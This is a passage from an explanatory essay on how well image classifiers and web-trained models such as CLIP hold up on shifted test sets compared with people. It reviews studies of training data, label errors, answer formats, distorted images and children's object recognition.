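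They also do not show that a machine needs recurrent connections. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared 218 people with 15 networks, some of them recurrent. The pictures showed objects that were partly hidden, scrambled or in front of a cluttered background, and people saw each one for 50 ms, with or without a mask. Larger networks did better, but recurrent connections helped no more than additional layers did. A deep feed-forward network may be able to do in successive layers what the brain does by using the same areas repeatedly.

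A feed-forward network has since matched people on a task that they solve slowly. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) used sets of three pictures, two showing one object from different viewpoints and the third showing a different object. The task was to find the odd one out. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, people scored 78.9% and a network called VGGT scored 83.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. VGGT had learned to predict depth and camera positions from several views of a scene. DINOv2, which processes each picture separately, scored 28.5%. The test does not involve naming objects, so VGGT might still be unable to name a rotated stretcher.

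People took about 3.2 seconds on the trials that the neural network VGGT solved in its earliest layers and 4.2 seconds on those it solved in its latest. Across groups of trials, the correlation between people's response time and the layer at which VGGT solved the trial was 0.80, but it was only 0.16 once the researchers controlled for the network's confidence. They caution that the same trials may simply be difficult for both people and the network, even if the two solve them in different ways.

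Some newer models can also spend longer on harder pictures by writing out more reasoning before they answer. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) compared the length of this reasoning with human reaction time in searches among letters and bars. The models' effort and accuracy broadly followed the human pattern, but the models differed from people in details such as how they counted. A fair comparison would have to control both how long people can look and how much such models can reason.

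## How models trained on web images regained accuracy

In early 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, but it matched a standard ImageNet-trained classifier on ImageNet and was far more accurate on all four newer test sets.

### Matching images to captions

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder that turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. In training, CLIP receives a picture and 32,768 pieces of text and must pick out the one that accompanied the picture on the web. Training changes both networks so that a picture's numbers become more like those of its own text and less like those of the other texts.

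If u is the list for the picture and v_k is the list for text k, the probability that CLIP assigns to text k is

p(k | picture) = exp(s × cos(u, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(s × cos(u, v_j)).

Here cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, the sum runs over all the texts, and s is a learned number that controls how strongly CLIP favours the best match.

The same calculation can classify images. To tell dogs from cats, a user gives CLIP the texts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and takes the one with the higher probability as the answer. ImageNet requires 1,000 such texts, one for each class. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP has not been trained on ImageNet's photographs or its list of labels. The term can mislead, since CLIP has been trained on many pictures of dogs with captions that mention them.

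### Equal on ImageNet, far apart elsewhere

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared its best CLIP model with ResNet-101, a classifier trained on ImageNet that has the same accuracy on that dataset.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
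| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |

CLIP and ResNet-101 are equally accurate on ImageNet, so better general accuracy cannot explain the differences between them on the other test sets. If ResNet-101 is typical of ImageNet-trained classifiers, these differences roughly equal CLIP's effective robustness, which is its accuracy beyond the level expected from its ImageNet score.

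The 74-point gap on ImageNet-A exaggerates CLIP's advantage over ResNet-101, because that set consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, and ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same network. The other sets aren't biased against ResNets in this way. CLIP's advantage also isn't limited to drawings and odd poses, since even on the ordinary photographs of ImageNetV2, ResNet-101 loses 12 points and CLIP only 6.

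The table gives each model's drop in accuracy from ImageNet only for ImageNet-Sketch, which has the same 1,000 classes, because ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have fewer. The drop is 51 percentage points for ResNet-101 and 16 for CLIP. ResNet-101's odds of classifying a sketch correctly are about a tenth of its odds for an ImageNet photograph, as they were for AlexNet, ResNet-50 and Swin-T. CLIP's odds for a sketch are about half its odds for a photograph.

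### Training CLIP on ImageNet

When OpenAI announced CLIP, it compared ImageNet-trained classifiers to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only the questions from past years. These classifiers learn from photographs that resemble the test photographs in every respect, including cues that work nowhere else. CLIP never trained on ImageNet, so it could not learn the cues found only there. Radford and colleagues add that CLIP can still rely on a misleading cue if it is common both on the web and in the test images. For example, most web photographs of cows show them on grass, so CLIP could still use grass as a cue for cows.

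To test the idea, CLIP's developers left its image encoder unchanged and trained a new last layer on ImageNet's photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years by other means. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 also rose, by 5.8 points, but it fell on ImageNet-A (by 1.9 points), ImageNet-Sketch (2.8), ObjectNet (3.8) and ImageNet-R (4.7). The new layer had therefore learned something that helps only with photographs collected the way ImageNet's were.

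These losses are small compared with CLIP's lead over ResNet-101. After the extra training, CLIP still recognised about 57% of the sketches, more than twice as many as ResNet-101. Training on ImageNet may explain some of the difference, but most of it must have another cause.

Radford and colleagues focused more on effective robustness, which fell by more than these losses because CLIP's ImageNet accuracy had risen. They found that, on average over seven test sets, nearly all of the benefit of zero-shot classification had disappeared. On sketches, much of it seems to have remained. The rough line through AlexNet and ResNet-50 predicts about 24% accuracy on sketches for a network with CLIP's original ImageNet accuracy and 36% for one with 85.4%, so CLIP's effective robustness fell from about 36 points to 21.

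They also trained the last layer on only a few photographs per class. With 16 per class, CLIP was as accurate on ImageNet as with zero-shot classification, but less robust. They did not retrain the whole network, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if training on ImageNet also changed the image encoder.

### A billion Instagram images

An earlier result had suggested that the training images mattered a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 that first learned to predict the hashtags of about a billion Instagram images and then trained on ImageNet. Its error on ImageNet-R was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same network trained only on ImageNet. The improvement is 33.3 points, although the paper's text says 37.5.

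This network was never trained to match pictures to captions, and the last stage of its training used ImageNet itself. A network can therefore become much better at recognising renditions without learning from captions or using zero-shot classification.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that the result showed robustness. Instagram users post a lot of artwork, and nobody had reason to think that the training images excluded it. If the network had seen thousands of cartoons and tattoos during training, ImageNet-R might not have been a distribution shift for it. They could not settle the question without examining the Instagram images. More training images alone were not enough, since ImageNet-21K had hardly helped ResNet-50.

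The same doubt applies to CLIP, whose training images also came from the web. CLIP did badly on handwritten digits, a simple kind of picture that its training data apparently did not cover well. According to OpenAI, it recognised only 88% of the digits in MNIST, a classic test on which people score 99.75%.

### Whether the captions mattered

CLIP differed from ImageNet-trained classifiers in many ways, so its success had several possible explanations. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022): the number of training images, the kind of training images, the use of language in training, the use of written class names in testing, and the contrastive method (learning to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones).

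To isolate the effect of language, researchers needed images with both captions and class labels. Many of ImageNet's photographs come from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training photographs. For 94% of these, the text included the name of the class. They then trained one network to match the photographs to their captions, as CLIP does, and another with the same image encoder to predict the labels.

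The network trained on captions reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and the one trained on labels reached 48.7%. Both kinds of network followed roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on most of the shifted sets, so learning from captions had not made networks more robust. Starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

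These networks were very weak. The captioned one recognised only 2.7% of sketches and 9.1% of ObjectNet images, so a modest benefit from language could have gone unnoticed. Fang and colleagues also used CLIP's training method on all of ImageNet, captioning each photograph with a short standard phrase that contained its class name. That network reached 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet and was about as robust as an ordinary classifier, which is better evidence that the matching method itself isn't the cause.

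They then did the reverse, keeping the varied images and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training produces extra robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone using SimCLR, a method that trains a network to recognise when two altered pictures came from the same original. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, which gave them labels for 1.7 million images, and trained the network as an ordinary classifier on those.

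| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all images and captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then labels found by word search | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two networks had similar effective robustness, and both had more than networks trained on ImageNet. Training the second still involved some language, since its labels came from captions, but the word search behind them used only class names, without any network processing the sentences.

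Fang and colleagues also ruled out the wording of the class names, contrastive training and the number of training images as explanations for CLIP's effective robustness. In over a hundred tests with different wordings, some seemed to raise effective robustness, but only by lowering CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Models trained on ImageNet with several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues had already found that training on smaller random samples of ImageNet changes accuracy but not effective robustness.

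They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more varied training images. Language helps indirectly, because anyone can collect captioned pictures from the web without paying people to label them. The experiments support this well for collections of up to 15 million images. OpenAI has not released its own collection, which is more than 25 times as large, so nobody could repeat the comparison on it. "More varied" is also a vague explanation, and it does not rule out that the web contains the test images or others very like them.

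### Removing pictures that resemble the test images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined that possibility with LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between the vectors a CLIP image encoder produced for them. By this measure, images in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R were generally closer to something in LAION than to anything in ImageNet's training set, while ordinary ImageNet validation images were generally closer to something in ImageNet's training set.

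About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION, while only 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches but only 35% of those with no similar picture in LAION.

The duplicates cannot explain much. Even if removing them lowered accuracy on those sketches from 69% to 35%, overall accuracy would fall by only about one point (0.031 × 34). The larger worry is the many pictures that resemble a test image without being copies.

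Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with a version of LAION that had 199 million images after duplicates were removed. For each test image, they measured its similarity to the closest picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test image than that. The large web collection that remained was no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. They trained new CLIP models from scratch on collections filtered this way.

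Accuracy fell slightly on some of the test sets but remained high overall. The researchers concluded that close resemblance between training and test images does not fully explain CLIP's performance. If CLIP had succeeded mostly by recalling nearly identical sketches, removing them from its training data should have made it do about as badly as an ImageNet-trained classifier.

They also found that the LAION images least similar to six ImageNet-based test sets were nearly useless for training CLIP. After they removed those images, CLIP did about as well with 100 million images as with 199 million. But they used the test sets to decide which images to keep, so this method doesn't show how to train a model that must handle unknown images.

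The deletion removes a drawing of a leopard only if the drawing is closer to some test image than any ImageNet picture is. Drawings of leopards in other styles remain, as do millions of drawings of other things. CLIP could still have learned from them how drawings in general relate to real objects.

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built two separate datasets from LAION, one of about 57 million natural images and one of about 16 million renditions. They compared a CLIP model trained only on the natural images with one trained on an equally large random sample of LAION. They estimated that 8% to 14% of such a sample consists of renditions. For 57 million images, that would be roughly 4.5 to 8 million renditions, several times the number of training photographs in ImageNet.

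CLIP generalised significantly worse when trained without renditions, at every training-set size tested. Replacing some of the natural images with renditions greatly changed its accuracy on renditions. The training sets in each comparison had the same number of images, so size cannot explain the differences.

The two studies are compatible because CLIP needs to have seen drawings in training, but not close matches for the particular test drawings. Web-trained models therefore regained much of their accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch because their training images included renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues were right to doubt that ImageNet-R was still a distribution shift for the Instagram network.

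This explanation is less certain for ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain only photographs. The web surely has more photographs of overturned chairs than ImageNet does, but nobody seems to have removed them from a training set and measured the result. Such photographs would be much harder to find automatically than drawings.

### Recent scores and the human estimates

CLIP fell 23 points short of the human estimate of 95% on ObjectNet and 13 points short of the estimate of about 90% on ImageNet-A. It is unclear which model first reached either figure, or when. Later web-trained models have very probably passed 90% on ImageNet-A. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes the scores of recent models on tests from the ImageNet era as saturating, or levelling off near the top. ObjectNet's 95% is harder to reach, especially for a model that gives only one answer per photograph.

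The best current scores on the four sets are also uncertain. The most detailed recent comparison of image encoders with general multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in words, is *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). It used 31,250 ordinary ImageNet validation photographs from 625 classes, so it is only an indirect guide to how these models would do on ObjectNet or ImageNet-A. The table shows some of the results, including the best score for each kind of model.

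| Model | Kind | Test format | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Image encoder, trained on ImageNet labels | Chooses among 1,000 fixed outputs | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | Image encoder, trained on captions | Matches the image to 1,000 class names | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o | General multimodal | Picks from 1,000 names in the prompt; other answers count as the nearest name | 76.4% | 82.4% |
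| Qwen3-VL | General multimodal | Answers freely; each answer counts as the nearest name | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | General multimodal | Picks from 1,000 names in the prompt; other answers count as the nearest name | 64.3% | 72.6% |

GPT-4o was released in 2024, and far stronger multimodal models have come out since, so these scores understate what such models can do now. The comparison is more useful for showing how much a score depends on how the test is set up.

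### How the answer format moves a score

A classifier like ResNet-50 chooses from a fixed list of classes, but a multimodal model can write anything, so to score it, researchers must restrict its answers or translate them into class names. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 625 photographs, one per class, in several formats.

| Choices given to GPT-4o | Accuracy, original labels |
|---|---|
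| Right name and three random names | 99.6% |
| Right name and three easily confused names | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 class names | 74.7% |

The model and the photographs are the same in every row, but the scores differ by 25 points. When the three alternatives are random, they might be a teapot, a canoe and a volcano, so GPT-4o only has to recognise that the picture shows a dog to choose "Norfolk terrier". CoCa's accuracy on ObjectNet photographs also depended heavily on the number of names it could choose from.

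Another problem with long lists is that models do not always choose from them. LLaVA-OneVision, a freely available multimodal model, gave an answer that was not on the list for 27% of the images, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Earlier studies had counted all such answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead used a text encoder to find the class name closest in meaning to each one, which raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%. When the model answered freely, without a list, and its answers were matched to class names in the same way, its accuracy was 62.0%.

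Answering freely did not help every model. GPT-4o scored 70.9% without the list and 75.4% with it, even when every answer outside the list counted as wrong. The ranking of multimodal models can therefore change with the answer format, and a model that seems poor at recognising objects may only be poor at keeping to a list of 1,000 names.

The wording of the class names also affects accuracy, even for CLIP. Radford and colleagues raised CLIP's ObjectNet score by 2.3 points by using ObjectNet's class names instead of ImageNet's names for the same objects. To interpret an ObjectNet score, readers also need to know whether the model chose among 113, 313 or 1,000 classes, and whether it saw whole photographs or Borji's crops.

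### How label errors move a score

Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel the 31,250 images with every ImageNet object they could find. The annotators saw a model's top 20 guesses as a reminder of the classes. About 38% of the images showed objects from more than one class. In nearly 10%, the original label was not among the new ones, and another 4% contained no ImageNet object at all. A model's answer now counted as right if it matched any of the new labels, and any answer counted as right for the images with no valid label.

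Under these more lenient rules, GPT-4o gained 6.0 points and some weaker multimodal models gained 8 to 11, but EVA-02 lost 0.1. EVA-02 had learned from ImageNet's own labels, including their systematic mistakes, so it had often received credit for wrong answers that matched those labels. On images whose single correct label differed from the original, EVA-02 was right only 27% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. Across all the images, the gap between the two models shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7.

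The new labels were also imperfect. Annotators rechecked the images whose new labels did not include the original one. They saw the competing labels in random order, without knowing which came from a person and which from a model. When GPT-4o had disagreed with the new labels, the annotators adopted its answer, alone or alongside another, about half the time.

Label errors lower the highest meaningful score on the newer test sets. If 5.8% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, as Volkov and colleagues estimated, a model that recognised every object correctly would score about 94%. If the true share is 10%, as one volunteer's checks suggested, it would score about 90%, which is also the estimated human score. Scores above 90% on ImageNet-A are therefore poor evidence that a model recognises objects better than another model or a person does. ObjectNet seems to have fewer wrong labels, at least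 2.3%, so its scores remain informative up to a higher level.

### New distortions for web-trained models

If web-trained models have already seen drawings, blur and odd angles, a test of how they handle the unfamiliar needs pictures that the web does not have. Li and colleagues made such pictures by computer. Their test set, LAION-C, takes photographs from ImageNet's validation set and distorts them in six ways:

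- Mosaic: small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the image.
- Glitched: parts of the image shift sideways and its colours separate.
- Vertical lines: short, bent coloured lines replace the image.
- Luminance checkerboard: neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker.
- Geometric shapes: hundreds of circles, stars and squares cover the image.
- Stickers: small patches of other photographs cover the image.

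Each distortion has five strengths, and the images fall into 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair. To check that the distortions were unfamiliar, Li and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance between their distorted images and LAION's. It was about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

Nineteen students saw distorted images for 2.5 seconds each in a darkened laboratory and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" in the table is a composite of the best performer on each distortion, and the average is the mean of those six results. The table also includes EVA-G, the most accurate of the 58 image models in the study, and a ResNet-50 with modern training.

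| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
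| Stickers | 7.0% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Average | 19.9% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

EVA-G beat the best person by 12 points on average, and both multimodal models beat the average person. ResNet-50 was far behind everyone. Models had improved greatly even on distortions they had probably never seen, which is evidence against the idea that web-trained models succeed only on familiar kinds of images.

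On mosaics and glitched images, the best person did better than any of the models. The models lead on average mainly because of the other three distortions, although people beat every model on the strongest version of one of these, the vertical lines. In the other two, shapes or stickers hide most of the object, rising to more than 90% of it at the highest strength. Li and colleagues think that models then often recognise the class from bits of background that remain visible. This shortcut works here because the distortions do not change what the background is, so a bird hidden behind stickers is still in its usual tree.

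Success on LAION-C is not the same as success on a natural distribution shift, mainly because LAION-C distorts ImageNet photographs, in which objects have their ordinary poses, viewpoints and surroundings. ObjectNet changes all three but leaves the picture clear. A model could therefore do very well on LAION-C and still fail to recognise a chair lying on its side in a washroom. Among the pre-CLIP models that Taori and colleagues tested, effective robustness to corruptions was almost unrelated to effective robustness on ObjectNet, but nobody appears to have repeated the analysis with LAION-C.

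Li and colleagues also chose how difficult the distortions were, adjusting each one until either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess at the highest strength. Stronger mosaics and weaker stickers would have given people a better average, so the 12-point lead is not an estimate of how models and people compare on unfamiliar images in general. Error consistency between models and people was at most about 0.45, so even the models that matched people's accuracy often failed on different images than people did.

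## What the gap between people and classifiers shows

The superhuman claims of 2015 rested on one comparison, in which a classifier made fewer errors than a human labeller on ImageNet. The four newer test sets support the following argument against reading much into it:

1. The new images pose the same task as ImageNet, with correct labels.
2. People's accuracy hardly falls on them.
3. The accuracy of ImageNet-trained classifiers falls a great deal.
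4. The best explanation is that these classifiers relied on shortcuts that worked in ImageNet but not elsewhere.

Their ImageNet scores therefore did not show that they recognised objects better than people do.

### Whether the task is the same

One defense of the classifiers is that these test sets changed the task. An ObjectNet photograph may show a mug on a table, and the answer "table" counts as wrong even though a table is in the picture. ImageNet's instructions excluded drawings, so by its rules a drawing of a lighthouse does not belong under "lighthouse".

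Clutter does lower the networks' accuracy, but even after Borji's most generous allowance for it, a gap of at least 15 points remained between ObjectNet and ImageNet. Wrong labels are too rare to explain the rest. The rule about drawings matters less than it seems to, because an ImageNet-trained classifier has to assign every picture to one of its classes, and "Afghan hound" is a better label than "mop" for a drawing of an Afghan hound, whatever the rule. The premise is weakest for ImageNet-Sketch, where a black-and-white drawing may lack the information that separates one class from another.

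### How much people and classifiers lose

There is much less evidence about people's accuracy than about the classifiers'. The 95% for ObjectNet is preliminary, and the 90% for ImageNet-A is its makers' own estimate. People do lose accuracy on some unusual pictures. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people's accuracy on unaltered pictures with their accuracy under 65 other conditions, such as a particular strength of blur, and found a significant difference in 58 of them. The difference for sketches narrowly missed the study's strict threshold for significance (p = 0.015, against a threshold of 0.01), so people probably do a little worse on sketches than on photographs.

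The argument would still hold with a figure lower than 95%, though. ResNet-152 was right on 29% of ObjectNet images, so people would be 46 points ahead even if they were right on only 75%. Viewing time is a more serious problem, since people who saw rotated objects for 40 ms did about as well as the networks. The second premise should therefore be that people's accuracy hardly falls when they have time to look. This condition is fair because the annotator behind the 5.1% error rate on ImageNet had no time limit either.

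ImageNet-A contains only photographs on which a classifier had failed, so part of the 90-point drop in accuracy comes from how the images were chosen. Nobody chose the images in the other three sets by looking at a classifier's mistakes, yet accuracy still dropped by 40 to 56 points on those sets.

### Shortcuts or too little experience

The fourth premise is stronger than the evidence supports. Classifiers do use shortcuts. On ImageNet-A, removing misleading backgrounds accounted for about 17 of the 25 points that ResNet-50 gained from cropping. But the best method for training ResNet-50 to ignore unreliable texture and detail recovered only about a fifth of its drop on ImageNet-R, so shortcuts may not always be the main cause of such drops.

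A rival explanation is that classifiers score lower than people because they have seen fewer and less varied images. People have seen far more than the 1.2 million images in ImageNet's training set, including many drawings and many chairs from odd angles, both of which are rare in ImageNet.

Even if a network fails on drawings only because it never saw any, its ImageNet score was still no evidence that it recognised objects better than people. The rival explanation does matter for deciding whether networks learn less than people from the same experience or simply had less to learn from. Studying young children would help to answer this, because they are the easiest people to find who have little visual experience.

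### Children and distorted pictures

In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2023), Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each picture appeared for 300 ms, followed by visual noise, and the participant then pointed to one of 16 icons. To keep the children interested, the researchers presented the task as training for a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide.

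One group saw grey photographs with some pixels turned black or white. Another saw "eidolon" distortions, which shift small parts of a picture so that its outlines become wavy and break up. The researchers gave the same kinds of picture to several networks, including SWAG, which had trained on 3.6 billion images, and a ResNeXt trained on ImageNet.

| Distortion | Ages 4–6 | Adults | ResNeXt | SWAG |
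|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: none | 70.6% | 95.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Noise: 10% of pixels | 56.1% | 83.8% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| Noise: 20% of pixels | 58.1% | 71.7% | 28.8% | 96.3% |
| Noise: 35% of pixels | 30.6% | 52.9% | 7.5% | 76.3% |
| Eidolon: none | 77.2% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Eidolon: mild | 63.8% | 92.1% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Eidolon: moderate | 55.3% | 88.3% | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| Eidolon: strong | 29.3% | 54.6% | 26.3% | 22.5% |

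On the two stronger levels of each distortion, the youngest children averaged 43% and ResNeXt 28%. Nearly all of the children's lead came from the noisy pictures. On the eidolon pictures they were only 3 to 5 points ahead, which could easily be chance because the network was tested on only 80 pictures per level. ResNeXt was well ahead of the children on mild distortions of both kinds. The pictures also slightly favoured people, because the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments.

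The children's lower scores on undistorted pictures came largely from a few classes. For example, they recognised 36% of the clocks, while adults recognised 97%. The children seem to have been unfamiliar with some kinds of object rather than worse at recognising objects in general.

Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images people have seen by a given age, counting each fixation of the eyes as one image. The youngest group, with an average age of about five, had been awake for some 99.4 million seconds and made 2.56 fixations per second:

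99.4 million × 2.56 ≈ 254 million images.

Successive fixations often land on nearly the same scene, so the researchers also gave lower estimates, down to 4.2 million. (They describe the lowest as one new image per minute, which would actually give about 1.7 million.) All of these figures are higher than ImageNet's 1.28 million, so the objection is right that even small children have seen more images. But a network goes through its training images many times. Ninety passes through ImageNet come to about 115 million images, within the range of estimates for a five-year-old.

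By the same method, the adults had seen about 2 billion images, eight times as many as the youngest children. Yet they kept only moderately more of their accuracy under the stronger distortions, about 69% compared with 59%. ResNeXt kept 28%. Most of people's robustness to these distortions is therefore in place by the age of five, and much more experience after that adds fairly little. SWAG was about as accurate as the adults on the stronger distortions overall, but it had processed 7.2 billion images in training, more than three times the highest estimate for an adult.

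These results count against the idea that people are robust just because they have seen so many images, but the kind of experience may still matter. A child sees the same cup from many sides, in changing light, and can pick it up. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024) suggest that children's robustness could come from such variety, from recurrent processing in the brain, or from both. Huber and colleagues tested nobody under four, and a four-year-old already has a lot of experience. The study also used no drawings or pictures of overturned chairs, so it is only indirect evidence about the four test sets.

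### A boy raised almost without pictures

*Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability* (Hochberg and Brooks, 1962) describes an older and more direct test for drawings. For the study, a boy's parents taught him words using only toys and other solid objects. Until he was 19 months old, they kept pictures away from him as far as they could and never named one where he could hear.

They could not keep every picture from him. There was a Japanese print on a wall at home, and he often travelled along roads lined with billboards. Six times, he either came across a picture book, which someone gently took away, or glimpsed the label on a jar of baby food. His high chair had a picture of babies on it, and one of his toys had pictures of elves. This stage of the experiment ended when he saw a horse on a television in the next room and shouted "dog", and at about the same time pointed at the high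 chair and said "baby".

Hochberg and Brooks then showed him 21 pictures of familiar things such as a car, a shoe, a doll and keys. With one exception, he saw the line drawings of an object before any photograph of it, so he could not use the photograph to work out the drawing. Two judges who had not been present listened to the recordings and tried to tell from his words which of eight objects he was looking at. For the line drawings, they picked the right object significantly more often than chance (p < 0.01).

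One child who recognises drawings without being taught what they mean disproves the claim that nobody can, but doesn't show how many children could do it, or how well. Deregowski (1972), in *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, concluded from experiments in Africa that perceiving pictures takes some form of learning. The two findings may concern different abilities. The one African study that Hochberg and Brooks knew of was about judging depth in pictures, not naming the objects in them.

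The boy's result is also weak evidence about how people compare with networks, because he had a small vocabulary and the judges had only eight names to choose from. ResNet-50, which had also trained on almost no drawings, picks the right class out of 1,000 for 24% of sketches, far above chance. So both the boy and the network could apply something learned from real objects to drawings. The boy's result does give a reason to doubt that people recognise drawings only because they have seen thousands of labelled ones. CLIP seems to depend more on such examples, since versions trained without renditions were significantly worse at recognising them.

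### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that studies like these often confuse performance, which is what a system does on a test, with competence, which is what it knows or is able to do. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that floats in the air than at one resting on a surface, so they know something about falling. They seem not to know this when they drop a toy over and over, but they do that because they have poor control of their hands.

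A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the limitations of machines, or giving each a different task that tests the same ability. For example, some networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". People who also have to choose from the networks' labels tend to agree with the networks more often than chance, though the answers look bizarre without that restriction.

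ImageNet-trained classifiers are at a disadvantage on ObjectNet because they must give one label to a whole scene. Cropping the photograph to the object removes this disadvantage. Their last layer may also be poorly suited to the new pictures, and retraining it helps. Each change raised accuracy, but a large part of the drop from ImageNet remained. The remaining drop therefore seems to reflect a limit in what the classifiers can recognize rather than in how they were tested, although a more accommodating test might still help them.

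Firestone takes a more lenient view of texture bias. Networks of the same design learned to classify by shape once their training images made texture useless, so Firestone reasons that they had been capable of it all along and had not needed to. This is true of the design but not of the particular network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which is the kind the superhuman claims were about. Saying that ResNet-50 "can" use shape could therefore refer to what the design can learn or to what a trained copy can do.

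Training images don't seem to explain some of the differences between people and classifiers. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine convolutional networks judged whether two abstract shapes were the same, and all performed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million.

The 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet understates how well people recognise objects, so the 2015 comparison with classifiers was unfair to them. About 24% of the main annotator's errors came from not knowing that the right class was among the 1,000 on the list, rather than from failing to see what was in the picture. Other errors, such as confusing two breeds of terrier, did come from not knowing enough about the objects, but more practice could have supplied that knowledge.

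Other comparisons favour people. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. The human scores of 90% on ImageNet-A and 94% in the Plymouth experiments may be inflated in this way, because people had selected the photographs for being recognisable.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

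Part of the dispute is about what "superhuman" means. It may mean that a classifier makes fewer errors than people on a particular test, or that it is at least as accurate as people under all the conditions in which people recognise objects. It may also mean that a classifier has matched people by recognising objects in a similar way, though "human-like" would be a better word for that.

ResNet's 3.57% top-5 error on ImageNet is still lower than the human annotator's 5.1%, and classifiers' failures on the four other test sets do not change that.

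These test sets refute the claim that the ImageNet-trained classifiers of the 2010s were superhuman under all conditions. The evidence is less clear for web-trained models. Geirhos and colleagues found that the best models of 2021 matched or beat people on most kinds of altered picture, but people with unlimited time scored 24 points higher than CoCa on whole ObjectNet photographs.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people and machines recognise objects in a similar way. A short-sighted person makes more mistakes than someone with good eyesight but may recognise things in the same way, and two very different systems can have equal scores. Whether they get the same pictures wrong is better evidence. On distorted pictures, Huber and colleagues found an average error consistency of 0.36 between people of different ages, but only 0.13 between people and networks. When shape and texture conflicted,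 even the youngest children went by shape 88% of the time, more than any network did. By these measures a five-year-old is much more like an adult than SWAG is, although SWAG's accuracy is closer to the adult's.

### Whether machines fail like people

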